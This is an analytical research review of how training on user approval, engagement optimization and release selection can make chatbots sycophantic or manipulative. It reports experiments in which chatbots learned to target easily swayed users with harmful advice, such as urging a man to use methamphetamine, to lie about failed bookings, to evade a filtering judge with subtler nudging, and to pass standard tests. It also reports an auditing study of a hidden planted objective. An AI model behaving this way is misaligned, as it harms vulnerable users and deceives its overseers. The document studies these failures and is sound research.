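One pair of prompts involves Mateo, a restaurant owner who has yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. The prompts differ only in his character traits. When the notes described him as open to feedback about his anger, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes. When they said he thought the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

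The average simulated ratings show how selective the training was:

| Chatbot | Rating from easily swayed users | Rating from other users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained only with easily swayed users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% easily swayed users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The chatbot trained on the mixed population pleased both groups more than the original model had. It pleased the easily swayed users less than the chatbot trained only on them did, so the targeting was incomplete by this measure. However, a forum post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that the amount of harmful behavior toward these users hardly depended on their share of the population. The researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the proportion. A language model can talk about Paris even though the city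 makes up far less than 5% of its training text. Similarly, a company with millions of users could collect many examples from a very small minority.

The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce behavior that tracks approval. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens in products, because the users were simulated and their tastes were simple. The easily swayed simulated users consistently rewarded validation and nothing else. Real people rate responses inconsistently, often don't rate them at all, and may later regret what they liked. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users do not represent real users in general, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority gives feedback like this. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which reward training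 led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

The model was also small, even for 2024. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behavior with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at recognizing vulnerable users, but also at recognizing that its advice would hurt them.

The most obvious objection is that the chatbot could practically read in the notes whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues addressed this with follow-up experiments in which half the users were easily swayed. In one, the only difference in the notes was that easily swayed users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described a dependent personality. In another, it had no notes, and both types of user began with identical messages,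 so it could tell them apart only by how they responded. It learned to behave harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily swayed users, but also in 20% of conversations with the others.

The chatbot therefore needed some information about the person, but not a description of the vulnerability. This is why feedback from users is riskier in this respect than feedback from hired raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. A chatbot with a memory feature, or one that is thousands of messages into a conversation, has plenty of information about the user who might rate its answer.

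### Failed safeguards and normal test scores

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first added safety data to every round of training, using public datasets of human preferences about harmless answers. This helped little, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix.

They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Some versions reduced the harm, but none reliably eliminated it.

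In the therapy conversations, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, and by the end of training it was removing almost all conversations. The chatbot still learned to give extreme advice. The researchers think this happened because the mildly indulgent replies that remained got better ratings than firm ones, and the chatbot extrapolated from the difference. If so, a model can learn to give harmful replies from a consistent preference among acceptable ones, even when everything harmful is removed from the feedback.

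The judge failed differently in the booking conversations. There the chatbot's booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. Without a judge, the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. When a judge was added, it instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by suggesting watching films with subtitles all weekend might be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each fix and the manipulation comes back in a subtler form.

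When the judge blocked one way of pleasing users, training produced another, which can make the chatbot look as if it had a goal. The judge removed the lies from the training data, the nudges remained and earned good ratings, and KTO made nudging more likely. No single version of the chatbot had to notice the judge or change its plan. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model learned to summarize loan applications from certain nationalities in more critical language while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. They guess that the model had learned a reflex to describe some applicants more harshly, without being aware of why this worked.

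Standard tests did not detect much of the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and a test of toxic language. One of the sycophancy tests measures how much a user's suggestion changes the accuracy of a model's answers. The original model scored 0.14 on it, and the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were easily swayed scored 0.13. A chatbot trained on safety data as well as for approval scored 0.06, but it still encouraged harmful behavior in therapy. A developer who relied on this test would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

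The chatbot could pass the tests without recognizing them because they contained no easily swayed users to trigger the harmful replies. One of the researchers guessed, in reply to a reader of the forum post, that scores would be much worse if every test prompt included the character traits of an easily swayed user. This qualifies Smith and colleagues' optimism about sycophancy. Behavioral tests can measure sycophancy, but testers have to know which users to simulate, and a company that trains its model on millions of clicks may not know which users the model has learned to treat differently.

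### What the reasoning traces can tell us

Williams and colleagues also asked some of their trained chatbots to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. The chatbots had not used a scratchpad during training, so no reward had acted on the reasoning itself, but training changed it anyway. In one conversation, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether he should take a little to get through his shifts. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote in the scratchpad that the drug was necessary for his job and that validating him was a therapist's duty. When they described him as willing to explore alternatives, it wrote a plan to remind him of the consequences of relapse.

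Most of the justifications appealed to the user's good. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's tendency to construct arguments for what they are already inclined to do. Occasionally a chatbot wrote openly in its scratchpad about exploiting a user's weaknesses. Writing out the reasons almost never led a chatbot to change its advice.

The researchers do not treat the scratchpads as reliable evidence of the chatbot's motives, because earlier studies had found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reaches its answer. The prompt was also unusually insistent. The researchers told the chatbot to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the root of its motivation, and then to question that too, because milder prompts had produced only vague answers. A model that has to keep naming deeper motives will produce some, whether or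 not they influenced its reply.

The content of the scratchpads is another reason for doubt. In the methamphetamine conversation, one stated aim was to keep the man coming back to therapy. Training never rewarded return visits, because each therapy conversation ended after one reply and one rating. The chatbot may have learned this aim from its original training text, in which therapists and businesses often want clients to return. If scratchpads can include goals that training never rewarded, they are weak evidence that the model has the goal that training did reward.

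### A goal, or a rule about certain users

In the mixed therapy experiment, the notes always matched what the user liked, so the chatbot could have earned high ratings by estimating what each person wanted to hear, or by following a rule such as "if the user depends on the chatbot, validate; otherwise, give sound advice". We can't tell from the ratings which it learned. Carroll's explanation, that the model learned which traits go with wanting validation, is consistent with both.

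Some of the other results favor a rule, most clearly those from the chatbot trained only on easily swayed users. When it later talked to independent people, it kept validating them and got an average rating of 1.4. The original model had got 6.8 from the same kind of user, so it had been able to please them, and a few rounds of training are unlikely to have erased that ability. The notes also made it fairly clear that these people wanted honest help. A chatbot that aimed at approval and could read the notes should have done much better. The trained chatbot might have aimed at approval while wrongly believing that everyone likes validation, but a habit of validating people is a simpler explanation for the score.

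Another test involved an imaginary user named Micah, who had always opposed methamphetamine and asked whether to use it. The notes added that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him and that he depended on the chatbot's guidance. A chatbot trained with 10% easily swayed users recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. The easily swayed users in training had wanted permission for something they were already tempted to do, but Micah had shown no such wish, so the chatbot apparently responded to the description of his dependence rather than to anything he wanted. However, Micah is only one invented user, and the researchers report no rating from him because they designed him to test whether the model could still justify its advice. He might have approved of any confident answer, since he took the chatbot's word as absolute truth.

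Other results are more consistent with approval being a goal. The chatbot that had to infer the user's type from the conversation was responding to people's reactions, which is closer to the skeptical-owner test than responding to a note about a favorite color. Some habits also carried over to new settings. The researchers trained one chatbot only on conversations in which users asked about trying something risky. In the booking conversations, it consistently lied about having made the booking, which it had never practiced in training, and its average rating was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. A general aim of pleasing users would explain this, but so would a broad tendency to leave out bad news, which had earned good ratings in its training. Chatbots trained on bookings did not become more indulgent therapists, so they had not learned a general drive for approval.

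A better experiment would change what wins approval while keeping the cue the same. Researchers could take the chatbot trained with 2% easily swayed users and add a record of past ratings to its notes. In half of the test conversations, the record would show that this person had given a thumbs-down to every reply that validated them and a thumbs-up to every frank one. In the other half, it would show the opposite. Crossing the two records with the two personality types gives four cases:

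| Personality in the notes | Past ratings favor | Habit of validating | Rule based on personality | Aim at approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easily swayed | Validation | Validates | Validates | Validates |
| Easily swayed | Frankness | Validates | Validates | Is frank |
| Independent | Validation | Validates | Is frank | Validates |
| Independent | Frankness | Validates | Is frank | Is frank |

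Training covered only the combinations in the top and bottom rows, where the rule and the aim produce the same reply. They produce different replies in the two middle rows.

The experiment would need some controls. The researchers should ask the chatbot separately which reply this person would rate higher. If it can't tell, its failure to adapt would not be evidence about its goals. They should also run the original model on the same prompts. Any obedient chatbot might become franker after reading that someone likes frankness, so they should measure how much more the approval-trained model adapts than the original does. The user should not ask for frankness directly, because the chatbot might then only be following an instruction.

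A further variation, in which the notes say that the rating buttons are broken, would test what kind of approval the model aims at. A chatbot that aimed at thumbs-up clicks would have less reason to flatter, while one that aimed to keep the user content would flatter as before. Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal makes it more likely that the model aims to keep the user content.

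A chatbot could also pass the test by following a more complicated rule, such as "do whatever the record of past ratings favors". Researchers could check for this by conveying people's preferences in ways the training never used, such as a friend's remark or a change in tone mid-conversation. If the chatbot kept adapting correctly, explaining its behavior would require a very long list of rules. Assuming that it seeks approval would then predict its behavior better, and on Dennett's view it would therefore have that goal.

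On present evidence, these small models more likely learned a rule about certain users than a goal of gaining approval. The rule is still bad for those users, since it applied specifically to the people least able to resist bad advice and standard tests didn't reveal it. But it supports LawZero's case less than a goal would.

### An objective that researchers planted

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. One team deliberately trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then audited the model using behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

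A model with this objective, called "reward model sycophancy", tries to get high scores from the reward model, whether or not its answers please the user. As an invented example, suppose a reward model gives too high a score to any answer that ends with a proverb. A model with the planted objective would add proverbs even for users who hated them. This is closer than flattery to what Bengio and colleagues fear, because the scores no longer match users' interests.

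Several of the auditing teams found the objective and the specific biases that the model exploited. Their success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without this access failed. The experiment shows that a model can have such an objective and conceal it from some auditors. It provides little evidence about whether ordinary approval training produces one, because the researchers deliberately gave the model this one.

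Smith and colleagues argue that even when researchers plant an objective in a model, its beliefs and motives are about as hard to establish as those of any other model. For example, a model trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase may be strategically deceptive or may have only a conditioned reflex. A model trained to exploit many biases might have a single aim or a long list of separate habits. The best test would be to tell the model about a bias its training never covered. It should start exploiting the new bias at once if it has the aim, but not if it has only the habits.

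If outsiders found no approval-seeking objective in a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT, that would be only weak evidence that it has none. The successful auditors in the experiment relied on the training data, which outsiders usually can't see. The company's own auditors would be in a much better position to tell.

### What to look for inside a model

Interpretability research could in principle go further than behavioral tests, because the claim that a model aims at approval is partly about what it represents. But a sycophancy direction in the activations, like the one Moskvoretskii and colleagues found, may represent only what flattering text is like. A model needs that information to predict flattering text, whether or not it aims at approval.

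Evidence that a model pursues approval as a goal would have to involve an internal estimate of how much this user will like a particular reply. Researchers could collect conversations in which similar replies please one person and annoy another, and check whether the model's activations predict the difference. They would then change the estimate inside the model and leave the rest of the conversation as it was. If the model became franker when the altered estimate indicated that frankness would please the user, and more flattering when it indicated the reverse, its replies would depend on expected approval. If it kept flattering regardless, the model would have learned to estimate approval but would not be using the estimate to choose its replies.

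Carroll saw a hint of such knowledge in the scratchpads, which sometimes identified the trait that made a user easy to sway. An audience member asked whether a model could learn to recognize these users so that developers could exclude their feedback from training, and Carroll thought this might be possible. A chatbot that can identify vulnerable users could therefore help protect them, if developers use it for this purpose before training it on those users' feedback.

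## How engagement and retention select models

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company can also favor models that please users without asking for ratings, because it can see how long people chat and whether they come back. Engineers may build a system to maximize these engagement signals, or managers may use them to choose which version to release. Even a company that does neither may face commercial pressure to keep its users. Researchers at Chai and Meta have published experiments on optimizing directly for engagement, while the best evidence about OpenAI concerns its release decisions and business incentives.

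### Optimizing for the next message

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company tried to make users stay longer and return more often.

Chai started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made the chatbot bland. It then trained much smaller models on records of past conversations to predict how users would react to a reply. One predicted whether the user would keep chatting, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and a third whether both would happen. Chai then used best-of-N sampling, generating four drafts of each reply and sending the one that scored highest,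 which left the chatbot itself unchanged.

Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a scoring model:

| What the scoring model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

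The version that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected raised retention by about a quarter and hardly lengthened conversations. A company could therefore truthfully say that it doesn't optimize for time spent and still be very good at bringing people back.

In other tests, conversation length rose by up to 70%. Parts of the paper are unfinished, with some results still written as "X%". It is good evidence that engagement is easy to optimize, but it does not show whether doing so causes sycophancy, because the researchers did not measure whether the winning replies were more flattering.

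### Hearts as a stand-in for retention

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta changed the model itself in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose this approval signal partly because it correlated with retention. New users whose share of replies marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up clicks, the figure was 5%.

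Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, alongside rewards for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live A/B test, a weight of 0.1 on the heart reward increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the larger gain is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The model's tone became more bubbly, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

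The model also learned to say goodbye more. People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" had earned twice as many hearts as the average message. At the higher weight, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some users got a farewell in the middle of a conversation. Both heart-trained versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Han and colleagues had picked a signal that correlated with users returning, but the model trained on it learned to close conversations. Training on approval need not increase engagement, even if the two were correlated beforehand.

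They also suggest using the reward model to decide what to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Meta could use the score to block a version that users would like less before anyone used it. Han and colleagues would combine this with checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the score mainly captures a positive tone. Screening on the score alone would hold back a blunter model even if its answers were better. They found retention harder to predict than hearts but name it as a possible target for future training.

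### What OpenAI measures

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. When the company hired a firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, some employees asked why that should matter. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. According to four employees, people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The update therefore did better on both approval and engagement, and the reporting doesn't show which counted for more.

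After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it wanted to keep for its gains in math, science and coding. That version was also sycophantic, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who complained about "the last couple of" updates. Brooks was probably using this version when he asked about pi.

OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it is not trying to hold people's attention. It says it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether users have done what they came for, and that less time in the product often means success. It also says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows ChatGPT is useful.

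This is all consistent with the Times's reporting on OpenAI's metrics, which is mostly about return visits. Chai's results show that retention can rise a lot while conversations stay about the same length. OpenAI's statement is weaker where it infers that ChatGPT is useful because people return to it, since Brooks came back for three weeks and it was not useful to him.

The commercial pressure is well documented, but it doesn't decide every release. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that OpenAI made its models more flattering to reach that goal. Two months before the Code Orange, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which validated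 users less and which some found cold.

### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that this encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona also alleges the design encouraged prolonged use by minors. Florida, which sued in June, alleges that OpenAI built a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximize engagement and subscription revenue, according to the Miami Herald.

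The states still have to prove these claims. OpenAI answered that it had already built in protections for children and would add more. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also pointed to its break reminders and said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That is a fair reply to the idea that the product absorbs most teenagers' free time, but an average shows little about the heaviest users. If 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would be about 13 minutes.

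If the lawsuits make OpenAI's A/B test results public, outsiders could check whether its more sycophantic candidate models brought more users back.

### Do people return to a flatterer?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports the best public experiments on this question, three preregistered studies with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict from a Reddit post whose author other readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of the author's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

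Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, participants also trusted the sycophantic AI 6–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. That 13% increase was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. After the live chat, the people who had talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

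Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that causes the harm "also drives engagement". This goes slightly beyond their data, because they asked people about their intentions after a single session and did not track who came back. They also compared the flattering AI with one that disapproved of the user, and had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from a dislike of being criticized. The reason would hardly matter to a company choosing between a flattering version and a franker one, though, because it would still see more people planning to return to the flattering one.

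The Times's account of the GPT-4o test is about actual return visits, but it rests on four employees' recollections and includes no numbers. Together, the two sources make it likely that sycophancy and retention are correlated over days or weeks. The relationship over months is much less certain, because users may tire of flattery, and the most vocal ones attacked the GPT-4o update almost immediately.

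### Selection without a reward

When sycophancy correlates with retention, a company's models can become more sycophantic even if the company never trains them on user reactions. Suppose it trains ten candidates only to imitate sample answers. They differ slightly because each had a different random starting point and data mix, so some happen to flatter more than others. The company tests each one on a group of users and releases the one with the highest retention.

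Let both traits vary among the candidates according to a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, a candidate that is 1.54 standard deviations high on retention is on average half as far above the mean on sycophancy:

0.5 × 1.54 ≈ 0.77 standard deviations

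The winner will therefore be more sycophantic than about 78% of the candidates the same process would produce. If the company builds the next ten candidates from the winner, and they vary around it as much as before, the second round adds another 0.77 standard deviations. After three rounds, the released model is 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than the original average, though no training step rewarded flattery.

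The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and several things could make the drift smaller. If half the variation in measured retention is noise from a short test, the correlation with the measurement falls to 0.35 and the rise per round falls to 0.54. The candidates may also become more alike, or flattery may stop attracting people once there is too much of it.

A company can also reduce sycophancy by first discarding the five most sycophantic candidates and then picking the one with the best retention from the remaining five. Sycophancy then falls by about half a standard deviation instead of rising, but retention rises by only about 0.7 standard deviations instead of 1.54. That is a large loss for a company with a target for daily users, and the filter requires a test for sycophancy.

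Selection of this kind also provides little information. Choosing one candidate out of ten provides about 3.3 bits, so five such choices in a year provide fewer than 17 bits, or about as much as 17 yes-or-no answers. This is enough to make a chatbot warmer or more agreeable if the candidates already differ in those respects, but far too little to build an elaborate strategy for manipulating people. Reward training on millions of clicks is a much more plausible source of such a strategy.

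### When accuracy favors changing the user

The company in the example selected models by retention. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that selecting by accuracy can also favor systems that influence people. This is more worrying for Scientist AI, because its customers are supposed to want accuracy.

A recommender that predicts which news stories people will click can improve by learning more about its readers or by making them easier to predict. For example, it might show so many sports stories that only sports fans keep using the site. A system that learns only from its error on the current reader gains nothing from this, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive to change the audience hidden. They asked whether it would stay hidden once a second process compared several systems and kept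 the best.

Their simplest test has no readers. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step, so a bad guess now makes a later one easy. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this.

The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes their learning settings. The programs now often made a less accurate first guess. Copies that happened to guess high had easier numbers to predict later, so they scored better in the comparisons and the procedure copied them. Each copy still learned only from its current error. Less accurate first guesses of this kind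 were more common in larger populations and with more frequent comparisons.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news site. Seeing a story at the top of the page made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top story became less likely to return. A small neural network was trained to predict each reader's click. In 20 trials, the researchers compared ordinary training with a population of 20 networks, selected for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. At the same level of accuracy, the selected networks had changed their readers more if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive.

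Because they built the simulation so that stories would change readers, it shows only that selection can increase such changes. Selecting every ten steps is also much more intensive than choosing a few releases a year. But the result gives reason to doubt that training a predictor only for accuracy, one question at a time, is enough to keep it from favoring answers for their effects. That also depends on how people choose between the trained systems.

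They also tried to fix this by repeatedly moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that any benefit from a change it had caused went to another learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

### A predictor with customers

Suppose a company sells access to a predictor like Scientist AI. People ask it whether their business will succeed, whether their partner is cheating and whether their theory is correct.

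Accuracy tests could miss flattery. For example, theories like Brooks's might be right 2% of the time, while one version of the predictor gives them a 10% chance. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Overstating the chance by 8 points worsens the expected score by 0.08², or 0.0064. If one test question in twenty is about users' own ideas, the average score worsens by only about 0.0003, which the company could easily miss. But customers might notice the more encouraging number and renew their subscriptions. If the company then releases the version with the most renewals, it is selecting for answers that customers want to hear.

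The bias would be hardest to detect on questions that nobody can settle soon. People will notice within days if a predictor is too optimistic about tomorrow's rain, but they may not if it is too optimistic about a new kind of mathematics. People might also trust a bare number more than they should. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy affected people more when they considered the adviser objective, and participants often described sycophantic models as fair or honest.

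Funding could have a similar effect. A laboratory that depends on a few donors or government contracts has a reason to favor versions of its predictor that rate those funders' projects highly, and funders can stop supporting a laboratory whose predictor disappoints them. This could happen even if everyone acts in good faith, because people tend to look harder for errors in answers they dislike.

All of this is an inference from chatbots and simulations. A probability gives a company much less room for flattery than a page of warm prose, and it is easier to check. The danger is greatest when the person who pays for the answer is also the person it pleases, but some customers would pay for accuracy. An insurer that relies on optimistic forecasts loses money, so selling mainly to insurers would probably make a predictor more accurate.

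### Keeping selection out

The most direct response is to forbid developers from choosing between versions based on what happens after deployment. *Whether a reward-free predictor would avoid these harms* examines LawZero's formal version of this ban. In practice, the ban would have to cover more than A/B tests. If users report errors and engineers fix them, the reports influence the next version, and people are more likely to report an unwelcome answer than a pleasant one. But a ban on learning from reports would leave real errors uncorrected.

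As a compromise, developers could use a complaint only as a reason to write new test questions, establish the correct answers independently, and compare versions on those questions. Users' annoyance could then affect what the developers test, but not which answers count as right. The developers could also score versions only on answers that nobody outside the laboratory has seen, much as Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed for oracles.

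Another reply is to sell the predictor as a monitor that blocks other AI systems' harmful actions, rather than as a companion. This would remove most of the risk of delusional spirals, because people wouldn't turn to it for encouragement. It would not remove selection, because the buyer would be a company that wants its agents to finish their work. If two monitors do equally well on published tests, but one stops 1% of actions and the other 3%, the company has an obvious reason to buy the first. An outside auditor could choose the monitor instead, so that whoever picks it doesn't benefit from lenient answers.

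Supporters could also place the predictor in a nonprofit, as Bengio did by founding LawZero. A nonprofit has no shareholders who expect growth, so it can accept losing users to a more flattering competitor. But it still needs money, and its structure can change. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 some of its staff still wondered why anyone would count users. In October 2025 it adopted a for-profit structure, and that same month Turley asked for 5% more users. Making the ban on selection legally binding would protect a nonprofit better than relying on its staff's lack of interest in usage figures.

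## How chatbots come to reinforce delusions

Companies have reasons to release chatbots that flatter, but flattery alone doesn't explain how someone can stay certain of something false for weeks. A chatbot might agree turn after turn until a passing idea becomes a conviction. It might drift away from the character its developers trained. Or the user might bring most of the delusion to the conversation. All three explanations may be partly true, but they differ in how large a role approval training plays and how much an honest predictor would help.

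### A hundred rounds of agreement

Chandra and colleagues modeled the first explanation with a user who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out thinking either answer is equally likely. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, and the chance that they say "dangerous" equals the probability they currently assign to it. The bot looks at two new facts, such as two headlines, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false view. The bot mentions one of them, and the user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the bot picked the fact at random and reported it honestly.

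Each fact for the false view multiplies the user's odds on that view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each fact against it divides them by 1.5. 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, the user reaches that level after hearing 12 more facts for the false view than against it.

This hardly ever happens with an impartial bot, because only 40% of the facts it mentions support the false view. A truthful but sycophantic bot picks whichever of the two facts better supports the opinion the user has just voiced. If that opinion is false, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both facts support the truth, which leaves the bot without a suitable one. A sycophantic bot that is free to lie can always make up a fact that supports the user's opinion.

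| Opinion the user has just voiced | Impartial bot supports the false view | Truthful sycophant does | Lying sycophant does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| True | 40% | 16% | 0% |

When the user thinks both views equally likely, the truthful sycophant is no worse than the impartial bot, because the average of 64% and 16% is also 40%. But a user who happens to hear a few misleading facts early on will voice the false view more often, and the bot will then offer more facts that support it. Once the user is more than about 71% confident in the false view, most of the facts they hear will favor it. Hearing three more facts for the false view than against it is enough to pass that point.

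Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each level of sycophancy, from an impartial bot that never validates the user to one that always does. They counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. The rate was very low with the impartial bot (below 0.8%, by the arithmetic above) and 50% with a bot that always validated the user and could lie. Even when the bot did this in only one reply out of ten, users became that sure significantly more often than with the impartial bot.

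Restricting the bot to true facts lowered the rate of delusional spirals, but one sycophantic reply in ten was still enough for a significant increase. The probabilities in the table imply that about 15% of users would end up deluded by a truthful bot that always picks the more agreeable fact. A bot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the lying sycophantic bot at every level. The extra harm therefore came from matching the facts to the user's opinion.

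The bot has no information about which view is true and doesn't plan beyond its current reply, so a user can become more convinced of a false belief over weeks without the bot having a lasting goal. If the first few rounds happen to favor the truth instead, the same bot will make the user very confident of the truth.

### Warning the user

The user in these simulations reasons perfectly but wrongly trusts the bot. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who knows the bot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is from its replies. These warned users spiraled far less often. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the chart of their spiral rates only goes up to 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned users.

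A bot that flattered warned users in 10% to 50% of its replies still misled them significantly more often than an impartial bot did. Above 50%, the rate began to fall, because constant flattery is easy to notice. A flattering bot that could mention only true facts misled warned users more often than one that lied, probably because choosing which facts to mention leaves fewer signs of bias. So removing a chatbot's fabrications but not its sycophancy might make the sycophancy harder to detect.

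Real users seem to cope less well with such suspicions. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but kept spiraling anyway. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. PPC Land reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found agreement in 86% of the exchanges in Brooks's chat logs and flattery in 91%. The simulated warned user would have caught a bot that flattered this often. Brooks may have suspected flattery but still believed the praise, or he may have enjoyed it too much to care, as people in some studies say they do.

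The model is weaker at explaining where a delusion comes from. Its users start by giving the falsehood a 50% chance of being true, but hardly anyone would think it that likely that they had discovered a formula that can take down the internet. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that users who start closer to the truth spiral less often. With their settings, a user who begins with 12% confidence in the falsehood has less than one chance in a thousand of ever reaching 99% with the truthful sycophant, about the same as with an impartial bot. This is because a sceptic mostly voices sceptical opinions, and the sycophant agrees with those too. The model therefore explains how a chatbot amplifies a belief that someone already leans towards. If they had no such leaning, something else must have given them the idea, perhaps the chatbot itself.

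### Do people behave like the model?

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar mechanism on 557 people. They used a classic puzzle in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". After each guess, an AI based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fit the rule. Participants guessed three times and rated their confidence each time.

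A sycophantic AI can mislead people here without saying anything false. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel that they were right, though the example fits both rules. The sequence 2-8-14 would have shown them their mistake. Batista and Griffiths compared five versions of the AI:

| How the AI chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
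| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about examples, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, told only to run the game | 5.9% |

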